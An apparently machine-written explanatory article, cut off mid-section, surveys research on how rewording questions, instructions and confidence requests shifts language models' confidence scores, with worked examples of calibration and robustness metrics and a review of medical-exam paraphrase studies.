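# How Much Language Model Confidence Changes When a Question Is Reworded

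## Confidence scores, rewordings and how a shift is measured

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token it might produce next. Researchers and developers use those probabilities, or the model's own statements about its certainty, to give an answer a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely the answer is to be correct. Ideally the score would depend only on what the question asks and what the model has learned, so equivalent phrasings would produce the same score. In practice, rewording often changes the score, and the size of the change depends on the model, the kind of score and which piece of text is reworded.

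In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model "The electrode at which oxidation occurs is called?" under ten wordings of the accompanying instruction, such as "Answer the question, give ONLY the answer" and "Provide an answer for the question, give ONLY the answer". The model gave the correct answer, the anode, every time. One common confidence score is the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether the answer is true. This score was 1.00 under five of the wordings and 0.00 under the other five. Another score, the confidence that the model stated as a number, was 0.95 under all ten. The researchers chose this example for illustration, and typical shifts are far smaller.

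Small shifts still matter to a user because software usually compares the score with a threshold. It might show any answer that scores 0.8 or more and send the rest to a person for checking. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 rate their own fixed answers to 99 trivia questions, and reworded only the request for a rating. Scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, which carried between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. These percentages are rough, since they represent only four to nine answers. In software like the example above, the wording of a request that the user never sees would have determined whether those answers were shown or sent for checking.

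### Five ways to obtain a score

Sequence likelihood is the probability of the whole answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a sequence likelihood of 0.36. Longer answers score lower because more probabilities are multiplied together, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. Both measures apply to one exact wording, so if a correct answer can be worded in several ways, the probability is split among them.

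When a question lists its options, confidence can instead be calculated as one option's share of the probability given to all of them. Suppose the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.30, the letters B, C and D probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and other tokens the remaining 0.50. Dividing A's probability by the total for the four letters gives a normalised confidence of 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), an early study, applied the same division to the full text of the options. Normalised confidence can still be high for a wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, which asks what process yields oxygen and sugar, the T5 model gave respiration a rounded 1.00 and photosynthesis 0.00.

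P(True) requires a second call to the model. The researcher shows the model the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) computes the score as P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)), so probabilities of 0.60 for "True" and 0.20 for "False" give a score of 0.75. Papers do not always use labels consistently. Meyer and colleagues also write of P(True), but they had no access to token probabilities, and their models reported the figure in text.

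Their score is therefore verbalized confidence, the number a model gives when asked how confident it is. The request can come in the same prompt as the question, as in Kim and Kang, who asked for a best guess and its probability together, or in a follow-up message, as in Matta and colleagues. The method works on closed models whose token probabilities are unavailable, but a program may not be able to read the reply as a number. Stated confidence also tends to be high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with ten options per question, the main models' mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their mean token-probability confidence on the same items, and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

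To measure sampled confidence, the researcher asks the question many times with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, groups the replies by meaning, and takes the share that agrees with the given answer. This method uses neither probabilities nor self-report. Matta and colleagues draw 16 replies and use a second model to group them. If 12 of the 16 match the given answer, it scores 0.75. With 16 replies, the score can only change in steps of 1/16. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra samples, so their score can only change in steps of 1/3.

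### The four texts that someone can reword

Behind a scored answer lie up to four texts, and an experiment can reword any of them while it leaves the others alone.

The most obvious thing to reword is the question itself. *PSF-Med* (2026) collects pairs of equivalent questions about chest X-rays, for models that read images as well as text. One such model, MedGemma 4B, answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" but no to "Does the image demonstrate fluid in the pleural space?"

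The task instruction specifies how the model should reply, for example as briefly as possible. Xia and colleagues varied this instruction in the anode example. The request for a confidence score is separate, and Meyer and colleagues reworded it in two ways. In one version, they asked for the probability of being correct on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, they asked for the probability of being wrong and subtracted it from one.

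Finally, the answer itself can be reworded, which matters whenever a method scores a supplied answer. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a reading question asks for a description of a person who practised for months before a driving test. The correct option "devoted" received a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" received 0.94. Verbalized confidence shows a smaller effect. Kim and Kang gave five open models two accepted forms of the correct answer to trivia questions. The models stated 0.114 higher confidence in the form that the dataset treats as its main reference than in the first alias on its list. The difference vanished where the two forms were identical.

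The effect of rewording one of these texts is a poor guide to the effect of rewording another. Xia and colleagues measured how much verbalized confidence varied when they reworded the task instruction and when they reworded the request for confidence. The standard deviation of a question's scores averaged 0.014 for reworded instructions and 0.087, about six times as much, for reworded requests. They suggest that this is because the model usually gives the same answer after a reworded instruction, so the follow-up request for a score is almost the same text as before. Their requests also differed more drastically than their instructions did, since some changed the response scale from numbers to phrases like "Highly Likely".

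Kim and Kang held each question and answer fixed and changed the surrounding prompt. The mean token-probability score of the same answers rose from 0.149 with the bare question to 0.732 with the full prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability. Single answers in the examples above moved further, but this is a very large change for an average over thousands of answers. It is better read as an effect of context than of paraphrase, because the two prompts ask for different things. Either way, a threshold chosen under one prompt is useless under the other.

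### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is separate from stability under rewording. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match accuracy, so that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A calibration curve plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and observed accuracy on the vertical, and a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal.

In a hypothetical set of ten answers, five have a confidence score of 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have a score of 0.6, and two of those are right. The calibration curve therefore has two points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4). Both are below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence.

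Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve in one number. It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, then averages the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. In the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The choice of bins is a convention. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, while Meyer and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Matta and colleagues use twenty bins and a variant of ECE that takes the square root of the weighted average of the squared gaps, which gives 0.158 in the example.

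The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 0.9 confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong answer at 0.9 scores 0.81. The ten answers average 0.225.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination, which is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

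A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If the model had scored all ten answers at 0.6, which happens to be its overall accuracy, its ECE would be a perfect 0 but its AUROC would drop to 0.5. Matta and colleagues use a constant score like this to argue that calibration is too weak a standard on its own. The measures can also miss changes caused by rewording. Suppose a new phrasing lowers one right answer from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises another right answer from 0.6 to 0.9. Users asking those two questions would see quite different scores than before, but the ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC would stay the same, so measuring a shift requires comparing scores question by question.

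### Measuring the shift

A confidence shift is the difference between the scores for two wordings of the same question. When a question has more than two wordings, researchers can summarise the differences in several ways. For example, a question might score 0.90 under its original wording and 0.80, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.85 under four rewordings.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference from the original | (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.05) / 4 | 0.125 |
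| Standard deviation around the mean of 0.80 | √(0.055 / 5) | 0.105 |
| Largest gap | 0.90 − 0.60 | 0.30 |

All three results describe the same five numbers, and a study could accurately report any of them. The mean absolute difference depends on which wording counts as the original. If it were the one that scored 0.60, the result would be 0.25. The largest gap can grow but never shrink as a study adds wordings, so a gap over ten paraphrases is not comparable with a gap over two. The standard deviation tends to be small, and for two wordings it is exactly half the difference between their scores (dividing by the number of scores, as in the table). Xia and colleagues then subtract the average standard deviation from 1, so a robustness of 0.913 sounds close to perfect but represents a typical deviation of 0.087.

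A mean shift also doesn't show how the changes are spread across questions. A mean of 0.05 could come from confidence changing by 0.05 on every question, or from it falling from 1 to 0 on one question in twenty and staying the same on the rest. It helps that Meyer and colleagues also counted the answers whose confidence changed by at least 0.2, which were 4% to 9% of the total.

Some studies report the correlation between scores from two wordings. *Look It Up* (2025) found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between two phrasings of the confidence request for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 queries, while *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.126 between two request formats. Correlation doesn't measure the size of a shift. If a rewording lowered every score by 0.2, the correlation would still be 1. If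 nearly all scores were close to 1 (saturation), small changes could sharply lower the correlation, while the mean absolute difference would stay small because the scores had little room to move.

### Three checks on a measured shift

A study can count a shift against a model only after showing that the two wordings mean the same thing. Automatic similarity scores are a poor guide to this. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can receive a high similarity score, although a doctor would act on them in opposite ways. Their stricter standard requires each wording to logically imply the other. Even careful lists of rewordings contain doubtful pairs. *PSF-Med* pairs "pneumothorax" with "a collapsed lung" and, in another question, "atelectasis" with "lung collapse".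 Pneumothorax and atelectasis are different conditions, but the everyday phrases for them are nearly interchangeable, so a model that changed its answer there may have been responding to a real ambiguity.

The study also needs a repeat baseline, which is how much confidence varies when the researcher repeats the same wording. This variation can be large for sampled confidence. Suppose that 75% of a model's replies agree with a given answer in the long run. Two batches of 16 replies to the same prompt will then differ by about 0.12 on average by chance, so a mean shift of 0.12 after a paraphrase would not be a detectable effect. Scores from a single deterministic pass vary much less. Xia and colleagues made their models pick the most probable token at every step, and Kim and Kang found that giving a model its own answer back changed its stated confidence by no more than 0.022 in any of their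 twenty combinations of model and dataset. Hosted models do not always allow such control. The Claude Sonnet 5 service rejected an explicit randomness setting, and Meyer and colleagues report no repeat baseline, so an unknown part of the 0.053 and 0.066 they measured for that model may be unrelated to wording.

Finally, a change of answer must be kept separate from a change of confidence. If a model answers yes with a score of 0.9 and then answers no to a paraphrase, also with a score of 0.9, the measured shift is zero even though the answers contradict each other. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that when multiple-choice questions were presented in six wordings each, an average of 15% to 30% of them drew more than one answer from the same model.

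Researchers handle changed answers in two main ways, and each has a drawback. One is to fix the answer and score the same string under every wording, as Kim and Kang do. This means scoring the answer in prompts that did not produce it, which they found affects the score by itself. Under a given prompt, the answer generated from that prompt had a token-probability score 0.187 higher than the answer the same model gave under another prompt. The other way is to let the model answer each wording afresh and keep only the wordings that led to an equivalent answer. Xia and colleagues did this and kept between 64% and 88% of the wordings, depending on the dataset. The discarded wordings are those that changed the model's answer, and its confidence was probably least stable on these questions, so shifts measured on the rest are likely to be too small.

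## Rewording the instructions and the request for confidence

Developers write and sometimes edit the instruction on how to answer and the request for a confidence score, which users rarely see. Xia and colleagues, the source of the anode example, reworded each separately. Their main experiment reworded the instruction and covered eleven models and ten ways of computing confidence, with 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (real search queries), SciQ (school science), TriviaQA and PopQA (facts about people and things, many of them obscure). The models range from 7 to 123 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4o, whose size is unknown. Eight of the eleven date from 2024, so the results mostly describe models that newer ones have since replaced.

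### Ten instructions around a fixed question

Five of the instructions begin with "Answer the question" and five with a form of "Provide an answer". Within each group, they ask for brevity in different ways, such as "as short as possible", "with minimal words" or "without explanation". The question never changes. GPT-4o judged whether the reply to each instruction meant the same as the reply to the first instruction, and the researchers kept only the wordings whose replies did. Two people checked a sample of GPT-4o's groupings of answers by meaning, and each approved more than 96% of them.

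With SD as the standard deviation of a question's scores across the remaining wordings, and N as the number of questions, the formula is:

robustness = 1 − (SD₁ + SD₂ + … + SD_N) / N

In the anode example, the sequence likelihood was 1.00 under five of the ten wordings and 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.89 and 0.72 under the others. The mean of all ten is 0.954. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.0714, and over three quarters of that sum comes from the score of 0.72. Dividing the sum by ten and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.085, so the robustness for this question is about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.8, software would withhold this correct answer under one of the ten wordings.

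The scale is easy to misread because robustness can't fall below 0.5. Scores between 0 and 1 vary most when half are 0 and half are 1, as happened with P(True) in the anode example, and their standard deviation is then 0.5. An average robustness of 0.95 is therefore a tenth of the way from perfect stability to the worst possible result.

An appendix to the paper relates robustness to the largest gap in scores between any two wordings. If no two scores for a question differ by more than a tolerance ε, their standard deviation is at most ε/2, so robustness is at least 1 − ε/2. For a tolerance of 0.1, the minimum is 0.95. If average robustness is below that, the scores for at least some questions differed by more than 0.1. A high value doesn't guarantee small gaps, however. A robustness of 0.92 is compatible with a largest gap of about 0.17, but the gap in the anode example was 0.28.

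### Which scores moved

Besides sequence likelihood, P(True) and verbalized confidence, the experiment includes several methods that need training data or access to the model's internals. Some of them use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. The ranges in the table span the four datasets, and each value is an average over models.

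| Method | What the score uses | Robustness | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.94–0.95 | 0.08–0.40 | 0.68–0.84 |
| Platt scaling | Sequence likelihood, rescaled to fit accuracy on training questions | 0.99 | 0.10–0.28 | 0.68–0.84 |
| Boosted probability | Token probabilities, adjusted for dominant tokens | 0.98–0.99 | 0.18–0.58 | 0.71–0.86 |
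| P(True) | Probability of "True" in a second call | 0.93–0.95 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Verbalized confidence | A number the model states | 0.98–0.99 | 0.15–0.61 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Calib1 | A separate classifier that reads the question and answer | 0.98–0.99 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.60–0.78 |
| Attention score | A summary of the model's attention | 0.99 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.55–0.61 |
| Hidden score | A summary of the model's hidden states | 0.98–0.99 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.52–0.61 |
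| SAPLMA | A probe at the last token of the answer | 0.86–0.92 | 0.14–0.26 | 0.67–0.88 |
| P(IK) | A probe at the last token of the question | 0.96–0.98 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.64–0.82 |

Most methods look very stable. SAPLMA's scores moved most, with a typical deviation of 0.08 to 0.14, followed by P(True) and sequence likelihood at 0.05 to 0.07.

SAPLMA's robustness is probably low because it is applied at the last token of the answer. In a separate test of answer variants, Llama-70B described the same lens as "Concave lens" and as "Concave", and SAPLMA scored the two answers 0.07 and 1.00. A new instruction can change the form of an answer in the same way. The robustness formula scores the model's own reply to each wording, and the replies only have to agree in meaning. Some of the measured instability may therefore be an indirect effect of the instruction, caused by small differences between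 the answers.

Platt scaling can make a score more "robust" without making it more useful. It fits a scale and a shift to the sequence likelihood and passes the result through an S-shaped curve. This preserves the ranking of the answers, which is why the two AUROC ranges in the table are identical, but it squeezes the scores together. When Mistral-123B answered a trivia question about the element with the symbol Ti, its sequence likelihoods ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across the wordings, with a robustness of 0.93. After Platt scaling, they ranged from 0.68 to 0.73, with a robustness of 0.99. If a developer converted the threshold in the same way, each wording would still fall on the same side of it.

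The follow-up request for verbalized confidence hardly changes when the instruction does. Across all the models, verbalized confidence was more robust than P(True). On GPT-4o, the only closed model in the experiment, it was less robust, averaging 0.962 compared with 0.976 for P(True).

### Model size and reasoning

Larger models were slightly more robust overall. For verbalized confidence, robustness generally rose with model size. For the other types of score, whether it rose or fell depended on the method and the model family. Xia and colleagues standardised the results within each family to compare methods and datasets on one plot, so the plot shows the direction of the trend but not its size in units of confidence.

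Only Qwen, OLMo and Mistral allow a comparison of model sizes within a family, because there is just one Llama model and GPT-4o's parameter count is undisclosed. In the Mistral family, the two small models are reasoning models from December 2025 and the large one is an instruction model from November 2024. Any difference between the small models and the large one could therefore come from size, training or age.

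The same two small Mistral models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, are also the only reasoning models in the experiment. Their robustness was close to the average for the instruction models. For sequence likelihood and verbalized confidence, the two groups differed by at most 0.01 on every dataset. P(True) was 0.02 to 0.03 more robust on the reasoning models in all four datasets, while SAPLMA was 0.07 less robust on SciQ and 0.04 less on TriviaQA. The researchers suggest that short factual questions require little multi-step reasoning. That is plausible, but it also means that the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning models on the harder problems people usually choose them for.

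### What the averages leave out

Robustness leaves out wordings that changed the model's answer, which is one reason to doubt that the table lets developers ignore how an instruction is phrased. The share of wordings kept was 88% on TriviaQA, 86% on SciQ, 70% on Natural Questions and 64% on PopQA, including the first wording, which always agrees with itself. Among the nine alternatives alone, about 14% changed the answer on TriviaQA and about 40% on PopQA. A user would surely consider a different answer a more serious failure than a different confidence score.

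If all nine alternatives change the answer to a question, the filter leaves only one score. The standard deviation of a single score is 0, so the question counts as perfectly robust under the formula as written.

Averages also hide rare but extreme failures. In the titanium example, Mistral-123B gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but its stated confidence was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. The robustness of stated confidence was therefore 0.50 on this question, although it averages 0.98 to 0.99. On the same question, SAPLMA ranged from 0.00 to 0.98 and P(True) from 0.01 to 0.84. A model would have an average robustness of 0.99 if its confidence flipped like this on one question in fifty and stayed the same on the rest. The paper doesn't report how often such flips occur, which a developer would want to know before relying on the average.

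A stable confidence score may still carry little information. A model that gives 95% confidence for nearly every answer will be stable under almost any rewording. Verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.61 on PopQA and 0.55 on Natural Questions, so it differed from accuracy by more than half the scale on average. Its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.66, not far above chance.

Xia and colleagues instead measured how much the score changes when the answer's meaning changes. They sampled ten answers per question, grouped them by meaning and compared the scores of the largest and smallest groups. They then subtracted the ordinary variation among equivalent answers. Verbalized confidence differed by only 0.03 to 0.08 between answers with different meanings, compared with 0.18 to 0.28 for P(True). P(IK), which is computed from the question alone, did not differ.

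Across all their models and methods, robustness had a rank correlation of −0.33 with AUROC and −0.47 with this sensitivity to meaning. Steadier scores tended to be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Robustness was almost unrelated to the Brier score, with a correlation of 0.02. Robustness is a poor basis for choosing a confidence score, though it is useful in one that already discriminates well.

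The experiment also tested only factual questions in English, and it excluded sampled confidence because the robustness measures themselves depend on comparing several answers. The instructions were all mild variations on a request for a short answer, so longer or more elaborate system prompts might have a larger effect.

### Rewording the request for confidence

When Xia and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and varied the request for verbalized confidence instead, the typical deviation rose roughly sixfold, which lowered average robustness from 0.986 to 0.913. Robustness fell on every dataset and was lowest on PopQA (0.895) and highest on SciQ (0.928).

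The researchers worded the request for confidence in seven ways. Three were for the probability that the answer was correct, on scales of 0 to 1, 0% to 100% and 0 to 10. Two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The last two offered thirteen phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", either as plain text or as lettered options. The researchers converted the phrases into numbers using a survey of how people interpret them.

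This conversion itself shifts the scores. "Almost Certain" becomes 0.95 and "Highly Likely" becomes 0.90, so no phrase can match a numerical score of 1.00. Suppose a model gives 1.00 for all five numerical requests and chooses "Highly Likely" both times it sees the phrases. Its standard deviation would be 0.045, about half the experiment's average of 0.087. It would be unclear whether the model had changed its confidence or merely picked the nearest natural phrase.

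Few of the seven requests change only the wording. The paper describes the "certainty" scale as running from 0 to 1, but the printed prompt uses 0 to 10. If the models received the printed version, only the "probability" and "confidence" requests on the 0 to 1 scale differ in wording alone. The fall to 0.913 is best understood as the combined effect of new words, new scales and new types of reply.

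*Look It Up* tests wording more cleanly and on more recent models. The study is mainly about web search, but it also compares two nearly identical requests for confidence on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One request was to rate confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other was to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude, and 0.84 and 0.86 with web search switched on.

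The study treats this as evidence that the scores are reasonably stable. But a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 leaves 23% to 29% of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other, even though the requests were so similar. Wording may not account for all of this disagreement, because the models produced the answer and the score together, so some answers may also have differed between the two prompts. The check also didn't measure how much the scores vary when the same prompt is repeated. Even so, this result is the most direct evidence here that recent models give broadly similar scores when only the phrasing of the request changes.

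In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make Qwen2.5-3B state high confidence in wrong answers. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The researchers averaged the logits for high confidence numbers, such as 80 and 90, and subtracted the average for low ones, such as 10 and 20. They then measured how much this difference changed when they replaced the model's wrong answer with the correct one. They compared their original request with three others on PopQA questions chosen because the replacement lowered the difference.

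| Request for confidence | Mean change in the signal | Top ten components shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.07 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | −10.63 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | −3.75 | 7 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | −3.35 | 6 |

The researchers emphasise the overlap in components, which suggests that the model produces its confidence in much the same way under each wording. The size of the effect was far less consistent. The same replacement changed the signal by an average of −3.35 under one request and −10.63 under another, about three times as much. Some of this may be noise, since the mean change was −8.50 in another control in the paper that used the same model, dataset and replacement. But the gap between −3.35 and −10.63 is much larger than the gap between −8.50 and −10.63.

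These numbers measure how strongly an internal signal responds to a new answer, not how much the model's stated confidence shifts. The paper does not report how the stated scores differed between the four requests. In the main experiment, changes in the signal correlated at 0.815 with changes in this model's stated confidence, so a wording that altered the signal's response probably also altered how the stated scores responded.

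Other edits to a request look like rewordings but change the task. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asks models how confident they are in "your answer" when the answer appears as the model's own reply, and in "the answer" when it appears in the user's message. A difference between these scores would reflect who gave the answer, so it would not count as instability under paraphrase. Adding an attitude to the prompt also changes the task. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the prompt in experiments covering 30 models. The attitude cues raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the models' token probabilities.

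### Why a new response format is a different test

Rewording a request for confidence doesn't change the possible replies, so researchers can compare them directly. If a model replies 0.9 to one request and 0.8 to another on the same scale, the confidence shift is 0.1. When the response format changes, the possible replies change too, and researchers must convert them before comparing them. The result then depends on the conversion and on the model's tendency to use particular numbers or labels, as well as on its confidence.

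Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, varied only the lowest and highest numbers allowed on the confidence scale. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its scores. Gemini gave a score of 100 for 68.4% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were correct.

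When the researchers raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models continued to give scores near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. The usual conversion subtracts the lowest permitted score and divides by the width of the scale, so a reply of 90 becomes 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 100 but (90 − 60) / 40 = 0.75 on a scale from 60 to 100. A model that gives 90 both times therefore shows a drop of 0.15 solely because of the conversion. The model arguably failed to follow the new scale, but the drop is not evidence that it became less confident in its answer.

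The scale also affected how informative the scores were. Dai and Wang used a ratio that compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it could do so given the model's performance on the task. A ratio of 1 means that the scores capture all the available information. Every model had a higher ratio on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the scale from 0 to 100. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and separated right from wrong answers less well than any other. Accuracy remained stable, so the difference came from how the models reported their confidence.

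*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* tested a much larger change of format. Its three formats were an integer from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "CERTAIN" to "NO_IDEA", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero. If the formats measured the same underlying confidence, they should rank the questions in a similar order, so the pass mark, set in advance, was a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair. All three pairs fell below it, with correlations of 0.126 between integers and labels, 0.247 between labels and the decision to answer, and −0.069 between integers and that decision.

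Under the scoring rule, answering with a probability p of being right earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero whenever p exceeds two thirds. At 90% confidence the expected gain is 0.7 points, so a model that acted on its stated confidence would never pass at that level or above. The models gave integer confidence scores of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed on 26.8% of those same questions, or about 3,500 times.

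The scores were inconsistent, but that doesn't show that paraphrasing the request was the cause. Because 87% of the integers were 90 or above, there was little variation for any other measure to match. The models were also small (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and may have been poor at weighing the points. The abstract attributes the low correlations to "slightly different prompt templates", but this understates the change, because choosing whether to answer under a penalty is a different task from stating a number.

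The low correlations therefore don't contradict the 0.84 to 0.88 in *Look It Up*, which tested much larger models and kept the same scale. A fair comparison would make both kinds of change on the same models, and the seven requests used by Xia and colleagues come closest to that. Between pairs of these requests, changing the number scale or key word generally preserved the ranking of the questions better than switching to verbal phrases did. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble with the lettered list of phrases, while the larger models were steadier. So for a developer, replacing a number with a list of labels is riskier than replacing "probability" with "confidence", and any threshold needs to be set again after the change.

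## Rewording medical exam questions

The question is in the user's words, unlike the instruction and the request for confidence. A specialist might describe a medical case in shorthand, while a patient might describe the same case in plain English. Alkaeed and colleagues measured how much the wording matters for sixteen open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Seven are general-purpose models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and nine are related models that developers trained further on medical text.

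The experiment used 200 multiple-choice questions. Half came from MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues compiled from medical licensing exams and mock exams (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020). The other half came from DiagnosisQA, which Yan, Fu and colleagues made by keeping the MedQA questions that describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis (*LLM Sensitivity Evaluation Framework for Clinical Diagnosis*, 2025). Because the two sets share a source, a result that appears in both is weaker confirmation than if the sets were independent. Every model scored higher on DiagnosisQA than on MedQA.

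Each prompt contained the question and five options, and ended with "Answer:". The model's answer was the most probable letter from A to E, and its confidence was that letter's normalised probability, which can't fall below 0.20 with five options. The options stayed in the same order throughout, since reordering them can change answers by itself. Nothing was sampled, so repeating a prompt would give the same score and any shift comes from the rewording.

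### Ten rewordings per question

GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in ten ways and left the answer options unchanged. Two of the rewordings expanded or introduced abbreviations, and two replaced clinical terms with lay ones or the reverse. Others reordered sentences, switched between active and passive voice, rephrased what the question asks, cut redundant words, or changed the format or the style of documentation. The prompt prohibited changing numbers, negation, timing, severity, drugs, doses, or the side of the body affected.

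The researchers then checked whether each rewording kept the original question's meaning, starting with entailment models. These models take two texts and estimate the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The test has to run in both directions because a precise statement can imply a vaguer one without being implied by it.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a separate study of medical questions, includes a paraphrase that is less specific than the original. The original question describes a newborn with "micrognathia, cleft palate, and a single overriding great vessel". The paraphrase, as the paper quotes it, mentions "distinct facial features" and the vessel. GPT-4o-mini answered A to the original and C to the paraphrase. A small jaw (micrognathia) and a cleft palate imply distinct facial features, but many other faces would also fit that description,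 so a two-way test should reject this paraphrase even though a one-way test would pass it.

Alkaeed and colleagues used three entailment models to check the rewordings, one of them trained partly on clinical sentences. A rewording passed a model's check if the model gave a probability of entailment of at least 0.85 in both directions and a probability of contradiction below a set limit. Rewordings had to pass at least two of the three checks, and 1,776 of the 2,000 did.

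Two language models, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, then judged whether each of the 1,776 rewordings kept exactly the same clinical meaning. A licensed clinician reviewed the same rewordings without seeing the models' judgments. The models rejected 23, and the clinician reviewed these again and reinstated eight. That left 1,761 rewordings, or almost nine per question.

### What the filter can miss

The entailment models accounted for 224 of the 239 rewordings removed, but they may not be well suited to long exam questions. MedNLI, the clinical dataset used to train one of them, pairs single sentences with shorter statements. Romanov and Shivade report average lengths of 20 and 6 tokens for the two in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018). The English questions in MedQA average 117 tokens, so a changed detail might barely affect the estimated probability of entailment.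 *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), which describes a competition on clinical entailment, also warns that acronyms can hinder such models and that some rely on sentence patterns instead of meaning.

The later checks reduce this risk but don't remove it. In *CLExEval* (2026), Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 142 clinically incorrect outputs to judge, and it approved 47.9% of them. The task was different and the judge was weaker than GPT-5.2, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's approval as proof. Clinicians also disagree with each other. When Romanov and Shivade had two radiologists label the same pairs of sentences, their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They mostly disagreed about whether a statement was definitely true or only maybe true, and checking paraphrases depends on the same distinction. Alkaeed and colleagues used a single clinician,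 so they couldn't measure such disagreement.

The filter may also have removed good rewordings, because the clinician never saw the 224 that the entailment models rejected. If most of these changed the wording heavily, the remaining ones would make the models look steadier than they are. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that a model's answers to an original and a harmless paraphrase agreed less as the paraphrase changed more tokens.

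### Three measures of instability

Suppose the correct answer to a question is B, and a model chooses B with a confidence of 0.62. On four rewordings of the question, it chooses B at 0.58, B at 0.70, D at 0.50 and B at 0.60.

- The answer-change rate, which the paper calls meaning-preserving variation sensitivity, is the share of rewordings that produce a different answer from the original. Here it is 1/4, or 25%.
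- The confidence shift is the mean absolute difference from the original confidence: (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.065.
- Worst-case instability is 1 if the model is right under some wordings and wrong under others, and 0 otherwise. Here it is 1, because D is wrong.

The paper averages each measure over the questions. Across the sixteen models and two datasets, the average confidence shift ranged from 0.04 to 0.09. Between 7% and 17% of rewordings changed the answer, and for 15% to 37% of questions, at least one wording changed whether the model was right. The table shows the MedQA results for the seven general-purpose models. Its confidence column contains the mean and standard deviation for the original questions.

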